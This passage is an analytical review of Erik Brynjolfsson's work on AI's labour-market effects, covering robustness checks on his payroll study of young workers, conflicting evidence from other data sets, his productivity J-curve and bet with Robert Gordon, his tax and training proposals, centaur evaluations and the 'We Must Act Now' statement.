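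| Held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Exposure to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Remote work | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Share of graduates | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| All three | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and more expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raise this objection in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and that controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. They concede that their measure of sensitivity predates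 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

Interest rates may still explain part of the early decline. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that, once they control for changes within each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably contributed to the earlier falls.

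**Remote work.** Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make firms less willing to hire them, and many jobs that people can do remotely are also exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. It does not have that effect in the payroll data, where the gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, but this does not settle which data set is more accurate.

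**Declines before ChatGPT.** Morgan Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed, and the payroll records show the same pattern. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. Relative employment was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, and a return to normal doesn't explain the further 17-point fall after that. This is a good answer to the claim that the pandemic boom and its reversal explain the whole decline, but it doesn't rule out a slower cause that began in 2020 and continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name remote work and disrupted schooling as possible causes of this kind.

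**Education.** Only the control for the share of graduates in an occupation changes the result substantially. It halves the estimate from −0.18 to −0.09, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, employers might be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, because formal schooling teaches the codified knowledge that AI reproduces best. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

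Comparing jobs within education groups gives the AI explanation a little support. In occupations with few graduates, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew, which poor teaching of graduates cannot explain. In occupations where most workers have degrees, however, young workers' employment fell by similar amounts across exposure levels. If AI were the main cause, employment should have fallen clearly more in the more exposed graduate jobs.

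Brynjolfsson and colleagues also excluded technology firms and computer occupations in separate tests, to allow for the industry's slump after its heavy hiring during the pandemic. Neither exclusion changed the result much, and five other measures of AI exposure gave similar patterns.

### The same years in other data

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. As a check, the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of −0.022 between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers for 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP figure for the same years is −0.132.

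The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is −0.213 in the survey and −0.231 in ADP. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Without the weights, the survey's national gap roughly doubles to −0.047, which is still far smaller than ADP's. The decline among young office workers therefore looks real, but the payroll figures probably overstate the decline among young workers nationally. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms that the payroll sample hardly covers.

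Tucker's study supports the payroll findings with government records that are independent of ADP. It compares industries within states rather than occupations, and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it was measured against a smaller workforce. Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT came out, which fits an AI explanation less well than it first seems to, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Tucker also finds some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

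Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This is compatible with fewer openings in exposed occupations, because a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 where remote work was more available, which gives Lambert and Schindler's explanation some support.

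The clearest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output. Yet earnings and hours did not change measurably for workers or whole workplaces, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to the abstract under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, this also holds for early-career jobs.

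Timing may explain some of the disagreement, because the Danish result extends only to late 2024, two years after the launch, and the American decline within firms became clear only during that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss effects on both. For example, a firm that only expects to use AI may already be hiring fewer juniors. Still, an adopting workplace that stopped recruiting would normally record fewer hours, so the Danish result is hard to dismiss for the period it covers.

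Humlum and Vestergaard also have data on who used AI, which the payroll study lacks. ADP's firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only group states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest, though these states also differ in many other ways.

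## His forecasts and policy proposals

The payroll study found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI but no general loss of work. Brynjolfsson expects total employment to hold up for the rest of the decade. In an August 2026 interview with the *Washington Post*, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, he predicted that by 2030 AI will be enormously more capable, productivity (output per hour of work) will be growing "meaningfully faster", and unemployment will be within its historical range.

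The range in the employment forecast is wide. American unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in 1982 and nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, so the forecast rules out very little. The productivity forecast is easier to test. It rests on a theory of why the gains from a new technology arrive late.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson developed the theory with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A technology such as electricity pays off only after firms retrain their staff and reorganise the work, and national statistics mostly don't count that effort as output. He told Paul Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025) that measured productivity first falls, because people are working without producing anything the statistics record, and later rises unusually fast.

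Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units a day. For a year it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output falls from 1,000 units a day to 900, so measured productivity drops from 10 units per worker to 9, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, the ten return to production and all 100 workers make 12 units each. Measured productivity then rises by a third, from 9 to 12, although the new method is only a fifth better than the old one. On a graph, the dip and the steeper climb look like a J.

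Brynjolfsson usually cites electricity as an example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. From the 1880s, factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. Managers took 30 or 40 years to switch to many small motors and arrange machines along the flow of materials. According to the economic historian Paul David, this change at least doubled productivity. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity sooner because people can use it without special hardware or skills.

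In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson estimated productivity growth of about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

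The timing of the speed-up is a problem for his reading. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported that the Labor Department's figure for productivity growth in 2024 was also 2.7 per cent. Goldman Sachs estimated at the time that only about 6 per cent of American companies used AI. On those figures, productivity growth sped up before most companies had adopted AI.

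Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth at 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 per cent between 2013 and 2019, and suggests that one such factor was firms shedding workers they had kept on through the pandemic. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raises another possibility, that spending on AI infrastructure is lifting GDP. Building data centres can add to output even if nobody who uses AI works any faster.

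Rock has a partial answer, which McAfee quotes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Rock thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve paper, which is mainly about generative AI. But if he is right, the recent figures are not evidence that language models have begun to raise productivity.

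Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually, so they differ from Brynjolfsson mainly over whether the gains have begun. He has sounded unsure himself. In August 2026 he said in Faster, Please!'s *AI, jobs, and productivity* that the returns had been "somewhat disappointing", which he called natural given the J-curve. Almost any growth figure fits the theory, since weak growth can be attributed to investment and strong growth to its payoff. Testing the theory therefore requires a deadline, which a bet provides.

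### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity in American private business outside farming will grow by an average of more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s.

Gordon expects AI to help, but less than electricity or computers did, because he doubts that it can automate a large enough share of tasks to move the whole economy. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, took a similar view in 2024. That argument is weaker now because AI can do many more tasks than when either man made it. Gordon's other point, that an impressive technology does not guarantee growth, has held up better. Smartphones and apps spread everywhere in the past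 twenty years, yet productivity grew slowly.

Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025 but was not claiming victory in early 2026. In an undated reading of the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters gave his side a 66 per cent chance. An early lead lowers the growth he needs later. If growth had averaged 2 per cent over the first six years, for example, about 1.5 per cent over the last four would be enough. He could therefore win without any AI boom in the late 2020s, and winning would not show that AI caused the growth.

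### Taxing wages and machines

Brynjolfsson's most specific proposal concerns tax. In "The Turing Trap" he imagined two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, each firm would owe $210 million. If the employees earned $100,000 each, the first firm and its staff would also owe about $15 million in payroll taxes, and the staff would owe roughly another $15 million in income tax. The government would collect about $240 million from the first venture and $210 million from the second.

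This shows how automation could shrink tax revenue, but it doesn't show that tax distorts a firm's choice, because the first venture also creates an extra $100 million that goes to its staff. The distortion is clearer when a worker and a machine compete for the same task. An employer pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax on top of the wage, so a worker on $100,000 a year costs $107,650. The tax therefore makes a machine that costs $105,000 a year cheaper than the worker.

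The tax code also taxed owners' income more lightly than wages. Brynjolfsson gave the top federal rates for 2021 as 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Owners could put off the tax until they sold, and heirs owed none on gains made before they inherited. The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 kept both top rates. It also permanently restored a deduction for the full cost of most new equipment in the year a firm buys it. Firms could already deduct wages at once, so the corporate tax now treats wages and most new equipment alike, but payroll tax still applies only to wages. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson still called tax policy "very skewed" towards capital.

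He would tax the two ventures equally, or even favour wages by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low-paid workers' incomes. The main objection is a classic result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, which implies that governments should tax capital less than labour. A tax on capital discourages investment, and workers with fewer tools produce and earn less. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in an endnote that he is reversing this result, and argues that widely shared prosperity also benefits people outside the firm.

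The objection is strong against a general tax on capital, because the tax would also fall on the tools that Brynjolfsson himself says raise workers' wages. A wage subsidy avoids this problem, but the government has to raise the money for it elsewhere.

### Incentives, training and speed

Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to mandates and bans because officials cannot tell in advance which technologies will augment workers and which will replace them. A carbon tax works similarly, favoring cleaner methods without requiring a particular one. But abolishing payroll tax would not save a $100,000 job that AI can do for $10,000, because such incentives matter only when human labor and AI cost about the same.

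The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* makes a broader objection. It blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers relative to employers, and argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Brynjolfsson's theory is also about bargaining power, but his tax proposals would leave firms owning the knowledge they have codified.

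Brynjolfsson estimates that firms may need to spend nine dollars on people's skills and other human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. They have reason to spend too little on training, because workers may leave before the firm recovers its money. If $10,000 of training raises a worker's output by $15,000 over several years, but she leaves for a competitor halfway through, her employer recovers only $7,500. An employer who expects this won't pay for the training, although it is worth more than it costs. Workers often cannot borrow to pay for it themselves. Brynjolfsson concludes that government should provide training or subsidise firms that do.

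The usual objection to retraining is that it has a poor record. In NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025), the host Steve Inskeep told Brynjolfsson that such programmes had done little for the industrial Midwest. Brynjolfsson replied that educated people still earn more and that retraining can move people into new kinds of work, especially face-to-face work. The first point is weak because graduates' earnings are poor evidence of whether a course helps a laid-off worker of fifty, and his own payroll study suggests that AI substitutes for what formal courses teach.

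His argument is stronger when he applies it to beginners. Firms that stop hiring juniors save money now but will lack experienced staff later, and each can hope to hire people another firm has trained. A subsidy for on-the-job training would address this directly, and the training would teach the tacit knowledge that the payroll study associates with growing employment. He also told McKinsey that AI can be a great teacher.

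Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that the solution was "not to slow down technology". By August 2026 he granted that technology can change too fast, since society has to digest the change, but he would still respond by putting more resources into understanding and adapting to it. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sets out a policy framework that includes "brakes", along with "steers", "buffers" and "shifts". The J-curve gives some support for brakes. If reorganising work took decades with electricity and still takes years with AI, money may not speed up adaptation enough. He also says he wants to extend the period in which people still have an important role in production, and slower progress would be one way to do that.

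### Scoring people and AI together

"The Turing Trap" asked for benchmarks that would steer engineers away from imitating humans. Developers tend to improve whatever benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks test the AI alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player working with a computer.

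Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains the scoring. Each evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The team's performance with model *i* is

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *L* to zero gives the AI's score alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person's.

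Suppose a person working alone for an hour scores 50 out of 100. Model A scores 70 alone and 85 with the person, while model B scores 75 alone and 78 with the person. An ordinary leaderboard ranks B first, but a centaur evaluation ranks A first. The person adds 15 points to A and 3 to B. Evaluators can also measure how much one more minute of human time adds to the score, written $\partial f_i/\partial L$. This is close to the quantity that limits what an employer will pay for an hour of labour.

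Tests with people cost more than automated ones and are harder to reproduce. Nobody yet has a trusted way to simulate the human participants. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations. Other groups have taken up the idea. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). *CentaurEval* (2025) tested collaboration on coding tasks with 45 participants.

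A more serious problem is that a high team score does not protect jobs. If a tool doubles what each person can do, a firm may halve its staff. The person's contribution may also shrink towards zero as models improve, and a centaur evaluation would record that decline but could not prevent it. This has happened in chess, where the best programs no longer need human help.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Agrawal had criticised "The Turing Trap" in 2023, Korinek was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Cunningham was at METR, which evaluates AI models. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It had almost 2,000 signatures within days,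 according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

The statement makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

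The statement proposes no tax, law or programme. Axios attributes its broad support to "tight and vague" wording. Acemoglu, for example, signed it although his productivity estimates are far lower than Brynjolfsson's. Acemoglu wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, so steering AI must come first.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution attacked the idea of steering, objecting that the statement tells policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His criticism of the statement is fair, since "guardrails" could mean almost any regulation. It applies less to Brynjolfsson's own proposals, because officials don't need to predict which technologies will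 succeed in order to tax labour and capital equally or subsidise training.

A month after warning of large-scale displacement, Brynjolfsson said that a job apocalypse was unlikely. The two positions are compatible, although the Slashdot headline presents the second as a change of mind. He had told NPR a year earlier that AI was both destroying and creating jobs. The warning describes what could happen over ten years, whereas his forecast covers what he expects by 2030. Displaced workers may also find other jobs, so displacement does not always lead to lasting unemployment. He has not given a probability for mass displacement by 2036, so it is hard to tell whether he regards it as a remote danger or a serious prospect, and the two would justify very different policies.

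### Measuring the change

Brynjolfsson often complains that governments and firms are "flying blind". His answer is a set of regularly updated statistics, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab introduced in June 2026 in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Its three parts include the Canaries Dashboard of payroll data and the Adoption Monitor, which collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI. Reported use has generally risen, although some recent workplace surveys show a fall.

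The third part, the Takeoff Tracker, looks for signs of explosive growth, in which machines replace labour so well that adding more machines is enough to drive the economy. In May 2026, seven of its twelve series showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the seven is total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Its growth had not departed from recent levels, which is somewhat at odds with Brynjolfsson's announcement of a harvest three months earlier. However, output per hour can rise without growth in total factor productivity if workers have more equipment.

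Capital's share of national income counts as strong evidence in the tracker because it keeps rising. The rise is a long-running trend, so it is poor evidence of AI's recent effects, but it is relevant to Brynjolfsson's concern about who receives the gains.

The exposure measure behind the dashboard is also open to dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures. They differed most on the jobs that people most want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The payroll study found similar patterns with several measures, so the dispute matters more for claims about a single occupation than for the overall gap.

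Brynjolfsson also wants better official economic statistics. He has helped develop GDP-B, a measure that estimates what free digital goods are worth to their users, and he would like it published every quarter alongside GDP. He told Faster, Please! that the government should be "massively boosting" its budget for economic statistics instead of cutting it.
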